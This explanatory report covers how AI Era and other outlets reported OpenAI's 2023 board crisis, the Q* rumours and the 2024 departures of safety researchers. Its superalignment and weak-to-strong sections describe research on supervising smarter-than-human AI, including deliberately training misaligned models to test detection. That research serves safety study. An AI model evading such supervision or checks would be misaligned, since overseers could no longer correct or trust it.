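# How AI Era (新智元) reported the OpenAI board crisis and the company's safety disputes

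## AI Era and the events it covered

AI Era (新智元) is a Chinese news outlet that covers artificial intelligence and publishes mainly through WeChat, China's main messaging app. Since November 2023 it has followed the board crisis at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Over five days that month, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to his return. Many people came to see the episode as a clash between those who wanted caution and those who wanted products and revenue. In February 2026 AI Era published an article rejecting the view that the crisis had been a dispute over AI safety.

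### The outlet and its articles

Yang Jing (杨静) founded AI Era in 2015, when she was a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which has ties to the Ministry of Civil Affairs. These details come from *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, compiled for English-speaking readers. ChinaTalk counts AI Era among the earliest and most successful AI media start-ups in China, and credits it with hosting the first World AI Conference in 2016. ChinaTalk may have meant a different event from the big Shanghai conference of the same name, which seems to have started in 2018. The Shanghai conference reached its eighth edition in July 2025, according to China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), and 2018 is the start date if it was held every year.

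AI Era publishes mainly through a WeChat Official Account, which works much like a newsletter inside the app and sends articles to subscribers' feeds. Anyone can open an account, and users include government bodies, state media, companies and independent writers. Readers often cannot comment freely, so a mistake in an article may stand without a visible correction underneath.

ChinaTalk describes AI Era's feed as a mix of "repackaged stories from Western tech media", accessible explanations of new research and material for enthusiasts, with little original reporting. It suggests two articles to newcomers, a test by AI Era's staff of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5-Codex and a breakdown of a paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with access to the model or the paper can do that kind of work from Beijing, but a dispute among directors in San Francisco is harder to cover from there, and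 an outlet with few reporters has to rely on people closer to the events.

An AI Era article usually opens with a headline and a lead-in (导读), a short summary labeled 新智元导读 that gives the article's angle. The body follows, then a list of references. The lead-in is often the best place to look for the editors' own view, since much of the body may retell other people's reporting. Readers can use the references to trace that reporting, but the list does not show which source supports which sentence. A compiled report is an article that editors assemble from other outlets' reports and social media posts, without interviews of their own.

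### Republication and translation

AI Era's articles also appear outside WeChat. 36Kr, a business and technology outlet that ChinaTalk likens to TechCrunch, republishes them, as do the web portals NetEase and Sohu and similar sites. These sites also carry work by QbitAI (量子位) and Synced (机器之心), two other Chinese outlets that specialise in AI, so readers can identify AI Era's articles by the signature 新智元 but not by the site's name.

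36Kr also has an English edition of translated articles. Its best-known oddity is that Altman can appear as "Ultraman", because 奥特曼 is the Chinese name for both him and the giant superhero of Japanese television, and a human or machine translator can pick the wrong one. The spelling is common in the Chinese press, and 世昕 (2023) also uses it in a timeline of the crisis for another outlet, 刺猬公社. Gerut's *萨姆·奥尔特曼证实重回OpenAI董事会* (2024), from Fortune's Chinese edition, uses the longer form 奥尔特曼, which avoids the confusion.

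Translation errors like "Ultraman" are harmless and easy to spot, but subtler changes are harder to catch. ChinaTalk reports that when 36Kr translated an English article by Zilan Qian on AI companions into Chinese, it dropped her comparison of American and Chinese regulatory concerns and her analysis of why the Chinese government regulates AI boyfriends. It also changed the "Great Firewall" to the "Great Wall". Qian attributed the cuts partly to political sensitivity and partly to length. Her case does not show that 36Kr alters AI Era's articles when translating them into English, but it is a good reason not to treat a translated sentence as AI Era's own wording.

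This report covers AI Era's November 2023 articles on Sam Altman's firing and return and the Q* rumours, its 2024 coverage of Ilya Sutskever and the safety staff who left OpenAI, and its February 2026 article. The text used for the 2026 article is an English translation, so its claims can be attributed to AI Era more safely than its exact wording.

### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what work a system can do, and leaves open whether the system thinks as people do.

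Building such systems took far more money than the founders had planned for. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a commercial company with what it called a "capped-profit" design. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

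The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even at the cost of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes at a time, and only directors without them could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft held a minority economic interest. It pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 change and raised its commitment to about $13 billion by 2023. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that this decision would end Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology.

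By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four members could dismiss Altman without consulting investors.

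OpenAI has since changed its structure. Under the arrangement it announced on 28 October 2025, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation. The corporation must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft held roughly 27%, and ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. Of the six directors of November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo sit on the Foundation's board today.

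### The superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made its most specific promise on safety, which concerned alignment. On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, announced a team that they would lead together. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and "superalignment" was their name for aligning AI much more capable than people.

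Sutskever and Leike argued that existing methods would fail for systems much smarter than their human supervisors. Developers were training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kind they rate highly. The method works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Sutskever and Leike expected that people would be unable to do so with much smarter systems.

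They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would use AI systems to help judge the output of other AI systems, and study how models apply what they learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught the worst cases. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

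The promise of resources needs a careful reading, because people often shorten it to "20% of OpenAI's computing power". OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power that it had "secured to date", to be spent over four years. That is a share of what the company had lined up by July 2023. If its supply grew quickly afterwards, the team's share of the total would shrink without any breach of the wording. The company also described the team as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so the team's fate is not a measure of all safety work at OpenAI. The team lasted until May 2024, the month in which Sutskever left the company, by the account in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

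### The board crisis, day by day

According to 世昕, Sutskever texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, asking him to join a video meeting the next day. At noon on Friday 17 November, California time, the directors told Altman that he was fired. It was then 4 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, so a Chinese article can date an event a day later than an American one. 世昕 gives the vote as four to two, but also writes that Brockman was absent and did not know about the meeting.

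In the public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chairmanship but keep his job. He resigned less than three hours after the news broke, according to Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO*.

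According to the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati was in charge until Sunday 19 November, when Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced her. Late that day, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of 700. Two days later, Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported that 700 employees were threatening to leave. Support may have grown in between, or one of the figures may be imprecise. The signatories wrote that the directors had undermined "our mission and our company",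 had offered no evidence against Altman and had negotiated in bad faith. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although Sutskever still sat on the board whose resignation the letter demanded. He wrote that day, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

Altman's return came late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so accounts differ on the date. Gordon quotes the company's announcement of an "agreement in principle" with a new initial board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Shear welcomed the deal as the path that "maximized safety" while doing right by everyone.

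Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported the formal reinstatement on 29 November. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that Murati would return to her old post, Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and a committee would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and was discussing how Sutskever could continue working at OpenAI.

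### The first explanations

The directors did not explain their reasons, which left others to suggest them. By the Monday, press coverage was presenting the dispute as one between safety and commercialisation. Hetzner and Ivanova cited a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to bring AI to market and how to reduce harm to the public. The tension had supposedly peaked at OpenAI's first developer conference, earlier in November. Within days, Fortune's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI* (2023) relayed a different theory from Reuters, which linked the firing to a research project called Q*. 世昕 instead described the crisis as a 宫斗, the palace intrigue of Chinese costume dramas, a label that emphasises personal rivalry over any disagreement about technology.

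There was evidence against the safety explanation from the start. On 18 November, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo quoted by Popular Science that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. But he was not on the board and said the firing surprised him, so he was poorly placed to know the directors' reasons.

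The independent review carries more weight. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024, the day Altman regained his board seat. Gerut reports that the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They traced the firing to a loss of trust between the board and management, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers as causes. The summary does not explain the loss of trust, so it leaves open whether the directors had come to distrust what Altman told them about safety, even if they did not think the products were unsafe.

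## What AI Era reported in November 2023: the firing, the return and Q*

The November 2023 accounts discussed here come from other outlets, and none is signed 新智元. They show what AI Era's editors could have used that month, but not how AI Era explained the firing, whose side it took or whether it believed the reports about Q*.

### The origin of the safety framing

Within hours of the firing, it was being explained as a conflict between safety and commercialisation. On the night of Friday 17 November, the American technology journalist Kara Swisher posted what unnamed sources had told her. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* reproduces the post. She described a conflict between Altman's side, which was pursuing profit and developing AI at a pace that some might consider dangerous, and a nonprofit side that wanted "more safety and caution". She wrote that one person on Altman's side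 had called the firing a coup, while another thought it was the right move. It was already Saturday in Beijing, so Chinese writers had access to this explanation for most of the weekend.

The Information, an American technology news site, also reported that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting after the firing, at least two of them asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The word "coup" soon became common in Chinese headlines too, so its use came partly from OpenAI's staff.

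On 18 November the Washington Post published *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023). According to its subheading, Altman had been pushing OpenAI to become "the premier business in AI", and some employees saw that as a betrayal of the company's mission. This complaint is different from Swisher's. An employee could object to a nonprofit becoming a business, or fear the technology it was developing, without sharing the other concern. The framing combined these complaints, and a third about speed, into one dispute with two sides.

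Gerut reports that the WilmerHale review also found that the directors did not realise removing Altman would destabilise the company, and that they gave him no chance to respond to their concerns beforehand. These findings make the directors look hasty. They do not establish what individual directors thought about safety, but writers who named safety as the cause of the firing in November 2023 were relying on anonymous sources, whom the company's own investigation later contradicted.

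### Other Chinese accounts of the same days

The Wallstreetcn columnist 葛佳明 took up the framing in *Altman被罢免原因来了?* ("Has the reason for Altman's dismissal emerged?"). BlockTempo, a Taiwanese cryptocurrency news site, also ran a version edited by another outlet, PANews. The column starts with the wording of OpenAI's announcement, which said that Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, had not been candid, had hindered the board's work and no longer had its confidence. The columnist considered this about the gravest accusation a company could make.

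In the column, 葛 says the most likely trigger was that Altman and Brockman disagreed with Sutskever about AI safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. 葛 also mentions two other theories, a quarrel over dividing the profits as OpenAI became a commercial business and a power struggle involving Microsoft and other shareholders. The framing is therefore offered as a judgement between rival theories, and the headline has a question mark. The wording is less even-handed. 葛 describes Sutskever as leading a 政變 (coup), made possible only by OpenAI's 奇葩 (slang for "freakish") board structure. A reader could accept that Sutskever was worried about safety and still see him as a plotter.

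*The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), an English version of a 19 November post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, describes a cause of the dispute as competition between two factions for GPUs, the chips on which AI models run. Altman's business faction wanted them for ChatGPT and OpenAI's planned store of customised chatbots. Sutskever's research faction wanted them for GPT-5, AI agents and safety research. A chip answering customers' questions cannot train a new model at the same time, so growth in one kind of work could hold back the other even if everyone agreed about the risks.

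This account fits badly with Swisher's, although both have a business side and a safety side. In the Zhihu post, the people who want more safety research also want chips to build GPT-5. They are therefore asking for faster progress at the frontier, which is hardly a cautious position. A dispute over chips is plausible, since OpenAI had promised the superalignment team a share of its computing power only four months earlier, but the post opens with "It is said" and offers no evidence that chips caused the firing. It also describes a dispute between Altman and "the board's investor representatives", but the board had none. The author has not changed the text since 19 November, so it is a useful record of what an interested observer believed on the third day of the crisis.

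Another Chinese account, on the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, spends less time on motives. Whatever the reason for the firing, its author argues, Altman and Brockman had fallen victim to a governance structure that they had designed themselves. Microsoft had put more than $10 billion into the company and learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. To show how odd its position was, the author sets out the order in which OpenAI was to share its profits, citing press reports:

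- The first investors would get their money out.
- Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
- Once profits reached $92 billion, Microsoft's share would fall to 49%, and the rest would go to other investors and to employees.
- At $150 billion, Microsoft and the other investors would hand their stakes to the nonprofit for nothing.

The author counts Elon Musk among the first investors, although Musk's money was a donation to the nonprofit. This mistake doesn't undermine the larger point. OpenAI's governance explains how four people could remove Altman, whether they acted over safety, money or personal mistrust, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to.

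世昕's version, which told the firing as a palace intrigue, was the most openly sympathetic to Altman. It begins on the Thursday evening, with Altman talking to a group of artists about AI in an Oakland warehouse while the 刀斧手 stand ready. These are the hidden axemen of Chinese historical fiction, who rush out when the host gives the signal. The article calls the next day's video call Altman's 审判, or trial. It thus presents the directors as assassins before the reader can consider whether safety was their motive.

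Fortune's Chinese edition carried a calmer account by Confino (2023), *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?* ("CEO removed, staff in revolt, Microsoft steps in: what happened at OpenAI?"). Confino wrote that Sutskever and his allies had been at odds with Altman for a year, as Altman commercialised OpenAI's products faster. He linked the quarrel to a wider debate about whether Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast suited a technology that some people thought could threaten human survival.

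He also reported that employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that Altman's departure put that valuation at risk. Their letter supporting him may have been sincere, but many who signed it also stood to lose money if he stayed away. The article appeared in Chinese on 22 November and still described Altman as heading to Microsoft, with signs that he hoped to return. By that afternoon in China, OpenAI had announced that he was coming back.

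### The letter about Q*

On Wednesday 22 November, when the crisis seemed to be over, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had two sources for the letter but had not seen it, and the researchers who wrote it did not reply to questions. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances, so even by their account it was not the only reason for the firing.

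The text of the story changed as it spread. Slashdot's *OpenAI Researchers Warned Board of AI Breakthrough Ahead of CEO Ouster* seems to preserve an earlier version, in which one source says that Murati mentioned a project called Q* to employees on the Wednesday and told them that the board had received a letter before the weekend's events. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had only told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy. Pakistan's Express Tribune republished a version of Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* in which OpenAI acknowledges the project and the letter in an internal message, sent after Reuters contacted the company, and the spokesperson's correction follows directly.

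Murati's message is independent evidence for the story only if she was confirming the letter, since she was a senior executive with inside knowledge. If she was just warning colleagues about forthcoming articles, she was repeating Reuters' own reporting.

The Verge then cited a source who said the board had never received such a letter, so it could not have played a part in the firing, according to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI. The two stories could both be partly true if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. However, nobody had produced the letter, and both accounts relied on anonymous sources. WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, which counts against the letter as a cause because it reportedly warned of a dangerous breakthrough.

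Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, gave Chinese readers a much stronger story than Reuters had. It covered the letter on 25 November in *两大AI流派角力* ("Two schools of AI wrestle"). The article's opening summary says that OpenAI may already have developed an AGI that surpasses humans, whereas Reuters had reported only that some people at the company believed Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for one. The article also turns the board's "grievances" into 不当行为 (misconduct), so a letter written by researchers appears in a list of Altman's misdeeds. It then goes straight from Murati's supposed confirmation to the breakthrough, without the spokesperson's correction in between.

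The definition of AGI suggests where these sentences came from. According to the earlier Reuters text, OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems "smarter than humans", and DW uses the same definition. The revised text instead describes autonomous systems that surpass people in most economically valuable tasks, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's Charter. An AI Era article on Q* that repeated "smarter than humans" would probably also derive from the first version of the Reuters story.

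### Why school mathematics caused alarm

The Information reported on Q* without mentioning the letter. According to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), The Information and Reuters both described a model that could solve simple math problems, and OpenAI had recently demonstrated it internally. The Decoder adds that the problems were at grade-school level and not in the model's training data, and that Sutskever was reportedly responsible for the work.

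Hetzner (2023) explained in Fortune why a model's ability to do maths would matter. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and he quoted the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker's description of such systems as "probabilistic engines designed to spit out what seems plausible". Plausible text can be enough for a useful essay, but a sum has a right answer, so a model that reliably solves new ones may be doing something closer to reasoning. Hetzner called this a potential first step towards AGI, which some people fear could come to see humanity as a threat.

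The press reports gave no scores, model size or test conditions, so readers could not tell whether the claim described anything new. OpenAI had already announced in March 2023 that GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school word problems, although it had trained the model on some problems from the same collection. Solving school mathematics was therefore not new in November, but it would have been news if a small model had worked out the method for itself and kept improving with more computing power.

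### Guesses from the name

With so little to go on, outside researchers started from the name. Many guessed that Q* combined Q-learning with A* search, two established methods.

Q-learning is a form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a score, written Q(s, a), for each action a that it could take in each situation s. The score estimates how much reward will follow in total if the program takes that action and then makes the best choices it can. At first the scores are guesses. After each action, the program works out a better-informed estimate:

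r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and the second part is the best score available in the new situation s′. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The program moves its old score part of the way towards this estimate. In a maze where only the exit brings a reward, the square next to the exit gets a high score first, then the square before it, and so on back to the entrance. Textbooks write Q* for the scores under the best possible play, so the project's name could come from Q-learning alone.

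A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route to a goal. For each point n it reaches, it adds the distance travelled so far, g(n), to an estimate of the distance remaining, h(n), and it always continues from the point with the lowest total. If one unfinished route has covered 4 km with an estimated 3 km to go, and another has covered 2 km with an estimated 8 km to go, A* extends the first because its total is 7 km rather than 10 km. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest.

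In mathematics, each unfinished solution would be a point on the map, and each possible next line would be a road from it. The system could use learned scores to judge which lines were promising, and the search would let it abandon a bad line and return to a better one. An ordinary language model writes its answer one piece at a time and has no built-in procedure for going back.

In a post of 24 November quoted by Digital Trends, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*. He wrote that replacing word-by-word prediction with planning was one of the main ways to make language models more reliable, and that nearly every leading laboratory was working on it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* that academic and industrial researchers were already pursuing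 these ideas. He also saw no evidence that anything under development at OpenAI was on a path to AGI. LeCun worked for a competitor and was openly scornful of Altman, but his technical objection did not depend on that. A method that many laboratories were exploring was unlikely to be a secret discovery alarming enough for a board to fire its chief executive.

The Decoder offered the most useful clue about Q* when it pointed out that Noam Brown, who had helped build the poker program Libratus, had joined OpenAI that summer. Brown had written publicly about the trade-off between using computing power to train a system and using it while the system works on a problem. Game-playing programs had improved a great deal when given more time to compute each move, and he wanted a general version of the method. It might make a model a thousand times slower and more costly to run, he wrote, but people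 would pay a high price for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Decoder concluded that Q* was probably not AGI and might not even be a fundamental breakthrough.

At the end of November 2023, Altman came close to confirming that Q* existed when he declined to comment to The Verge on what he called an "unfortunate leak". In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project named Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. That September the company released o1, a model that press reports identified with Strawberry. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and found that its results improved with more training and more time per problem. This was close to what Brown had described. OpenAI's announcement of o1 mentioned neither Q-learning nor A*.

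## Sutskever, the superalignment team and the departures of 2024

Most explanations of the board crisis featured Ilya Sutskever, because he had voted to fire Altman and also led the team responsible for aligning future AI. The 2023 and 2024 accounts of him discussed here come from outlets other than AI Era, so they show what Chinese and American readers could learn about him but not how AI Era portrayed him then. The one article signed 新智元, from October 2026, is about three other safety researchers and cites Sutskever as an authority.

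### "What did Ilya see?"

The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) described Sutskever as a scientist worried about where his field was heading. A month earlier, he had told MIT Technology Review that his new focus was preventing an artificial superintelligence, a system that can outmatch people, from going rogue. Fortune also noted that he had studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google that year and warned that AI companies were racing towards danger. This background made a safety motive plausible, but Sutskever had held these worries for months while working alongside Altman, so they don't explain why he acted in November.

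His statement of regret on 20 November, in which he said he "never intended to harm OpenAI", made his motive less clear. He did not say that the board had been wrong about Altman's candour, so he may have regretted the consequences of the firing without changing his mind about the reasons for it.

Three days later, and a day after Reuters reported on Q*, the investor Marc Andreessen posted on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Andreessen had often ridiculed people who feared AI. Elon Musk replied that something had scared Sutskever enough to want to fire Altman, and asked what it was. Fortune (2023) reported the exchange and called the answer a mystery.

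The question, which became a meme, presupposes that Sutskever saw some frightening technology, but a director can also lose confidence in a chief executive because of how he treats colleagues or what he tells the board. Sutskever did little to correct that assumption, since he almost disappeared from public view after the crisis. A Chinese article on Coinlive from May 2024 mentions people who believed he had seen an AI system capable of destroying humanity, and quotes a user who woke up every day wondering what it was.

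### The weak-to-strong experiment

The superalignment team kept working in the meantime and published its best-known paper on 14 December 2023. The paper listed Sutskever as an author, but the accompanying blog post did not name him, and Gizmodo's *Ilya Sutskever’s Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI* described his role at the company as unclear.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) addressed the problem the team was created to solve, how people could supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. No such system existed to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. They trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on the correct answers to a set of language tasks. The small model then answered new questions, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those answers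 without showing it the correct ones. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers, which gave the best result they could hope for.

They measured success as the share of the gap between teacher and best result that the student closed:

(student − teacher) / (best result − teacher)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, GPT-4 gets 80% after training on correct answers, and GPT-4 gets 75% after training on the small model's answers. In the last case, GPT-4 has closed 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, or three-quarters of the gap. If it had only learned to copy the small model, mistakes included, it would have scored 60% and closed none of the gap.

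Even with ordinary training, GPT-4 did better than its teacher, closing about a quarter of the gap in this pairing. The researchers then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident answers when it disagreed with the small model. It then closed nearly four-fifths of the gap and performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, the model between the two. It also solved some hard problems that the small model had got wrong. The likely reason is that GPT-4 already knew a lot about language, so it only had to learn from the flawed answers which task to perform.

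The result mattered for alignment because a student model could surpass its teacher without access to the right answers. A reader who hears only that GPT-4 reached "GPT-3.5-level" performance could miss this, since GPT-4 was already better than that. Gizmodo's headline is also misleading, because the experiment involved no superhuman AI and the team had no finished tool for controlling one.

The results were also weaker on the task closest to OpenAI's products, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Ordinary training usually closed only about a tenth of the gap on this task. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for ChatGPT, may work poorly for superhuman models without further research. They also acknowledged that their analogy was imperfect, because future models will be trained on enormous amounts of human writing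 and may therefore copy their human supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

### The resignations of May 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May and named Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist. In a message to staff, Altman called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project. Sutskever wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

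Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned within hours of him. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, linked the two resignations to the earlier exits of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had also worked on the risks of advanced AI. Neither leader had given a reason by then. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post, described leaving without giving a reason as usual for the company's safety staff.

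Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on X on 17 May. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models. He did not describe a frightening discovery or accuse OpenAI of releasing a particular dangerous product.

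The Coinlive article nevertheless treated Leike's posts as an answer to the question of what Sutskever had seen. It described a conflict between the technical camp and the market camp over how much priority safety deserved, which had been building since the board crisis in November. But Leike's posts can't establish why Sutskever voted as he did six months earlier, because Leike had not been a director and was explaining his own resignation.

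The article also cites the American news site Vox, whose sources said that safety-minded employees had gradually lost confidence in Altman. This fits the record better, because the WilmerHale review had also traced the firing to a loss of trust, although between Altman's management and the old board.

Altman replied that he was grateful for Leike's work on alignment and "safety culture" and was very sad to see him leave. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI also defended its safety practices that weekend. The Coinlive article includes Altman's thanks alongside the accusation and highlights his promise of a longer post within days.

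Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, described the same events on 19 May as the second act of OpenAI's 宫斗, the costume-drama term that 世昕 had used for the November crisis. It contrasted Sutskever's polite goodbye with Leike's criticism, and reported the shortage of resources and the complaints about exit agreements. In the English translation, critics accuse Altman of "covering" departing employees. The Chinese was probably 封口, to seal someone's mouth, so an English reader could miss that he was accused of silencing them.

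According to Quartz, OpenAI had already told Wired on 17 May, the day of Leike's posts, that it had disbanded the superalignment team and that other research groups would absorb its work. The Coinlive article instead reported that Altman had sent a co-founder to take over the team. John Schulman, a co-founder, did take charge of the research, but no separate team remained for him to lead.

### The missing computing power

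The Coinlive author used 缺斤少两, a phrase for market traders who cheat on weight, to say that Leike's team had received less than the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it was promised. A subheading called the promise partly 画大饼, literally "drawing a big pancake", which means making an empty promise. Leike had written that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made its research harder, but he had not mentioned the 20% figure. The author, or an earlier source, must have connected his complaint with the promise of July 2023.

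Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) provided stronger support on 21 May, citing unnamed sources who said the company had never delivered that share. Their accounts agreed with what Leike had written under his own name, and he had been in a position to know what his team received. Together they are good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but they do not show how far OpenAI fell below its commitment.

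That depends on how one reads OpenAI's four-year promise. If it meant reserving a fifth of the chips secured by July 2023 for the team throughout the period, the team should have had them from the start. If it meant a total amount of computing to be used by July 2027, steady use would have given the team only about a fifth of that amount by May 2024, ten months into the 48. OpenAI could have fallen behind on either reading, but on the second it still had three years to catch up when it closed the team.

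### The exit agreements

Vox had meanwhile found a reason why so few former employees explained their departures. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many were probably worth millions of dollars. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the article's central passage on his blog.

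A friendly farewell was therefore weak evidence that someone had left on good terms, and silence was even weaker evidence. This applies to Sutskever too, although nobody has established that the agreement influenced what he wrote. The exit terms may also have distorted the public's view of the company, because they gave the former employees with the most to say about its safety work a strong financial reason to stay quiet.

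On 18 May, Altman replied that OpenAI was already changing its exit documents and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. Even if the company never took back any equity, the threat had been real, because people deciding whether to speak could not know that it wouldn't be carried out.

The Coinlive article reported that anyone who refused to sign would forfeit their shares. It called those who refused and spoke out anyway 硬骨头 (literally "hard bones"), meaning people who do not give in. Kokotajlo was the best-known example.

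### The count in August

By August 2024, Kokotajlo was saying that resignations had decimated the group working on AGI safety, meaning techniques to keep a future AGI from causing catastrophe (Fortune, 2024). Those who had left included Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

The weak-to-strong paper provides a check on the departures that doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's judgement of who counted as a safety researcher. At least seven of its twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of that month. They included Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom the company had dismissed in April over an alleged leak, as well as Kirchner, Burns, Wu and both heads of the team.

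But a list of names does not show why each person left. Schulman went to Anthropic, a rival AI company, to concentrate on alignment. He wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders were committed to investing in it. His departure added to the loss of expertise that worried Kokotajlo, but it hardly supports Leike's charge about priorities.

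### Later disputes

OpenAI closed another team with "alignment" in its name in early 2026, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. It moved the team's seven employees to other groups and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The closure resembles the one in 2024 partly because the teams had similar names. OpenAI created the mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, whereas Sutskever and Leike's team had worked on the technical problem of alignment.

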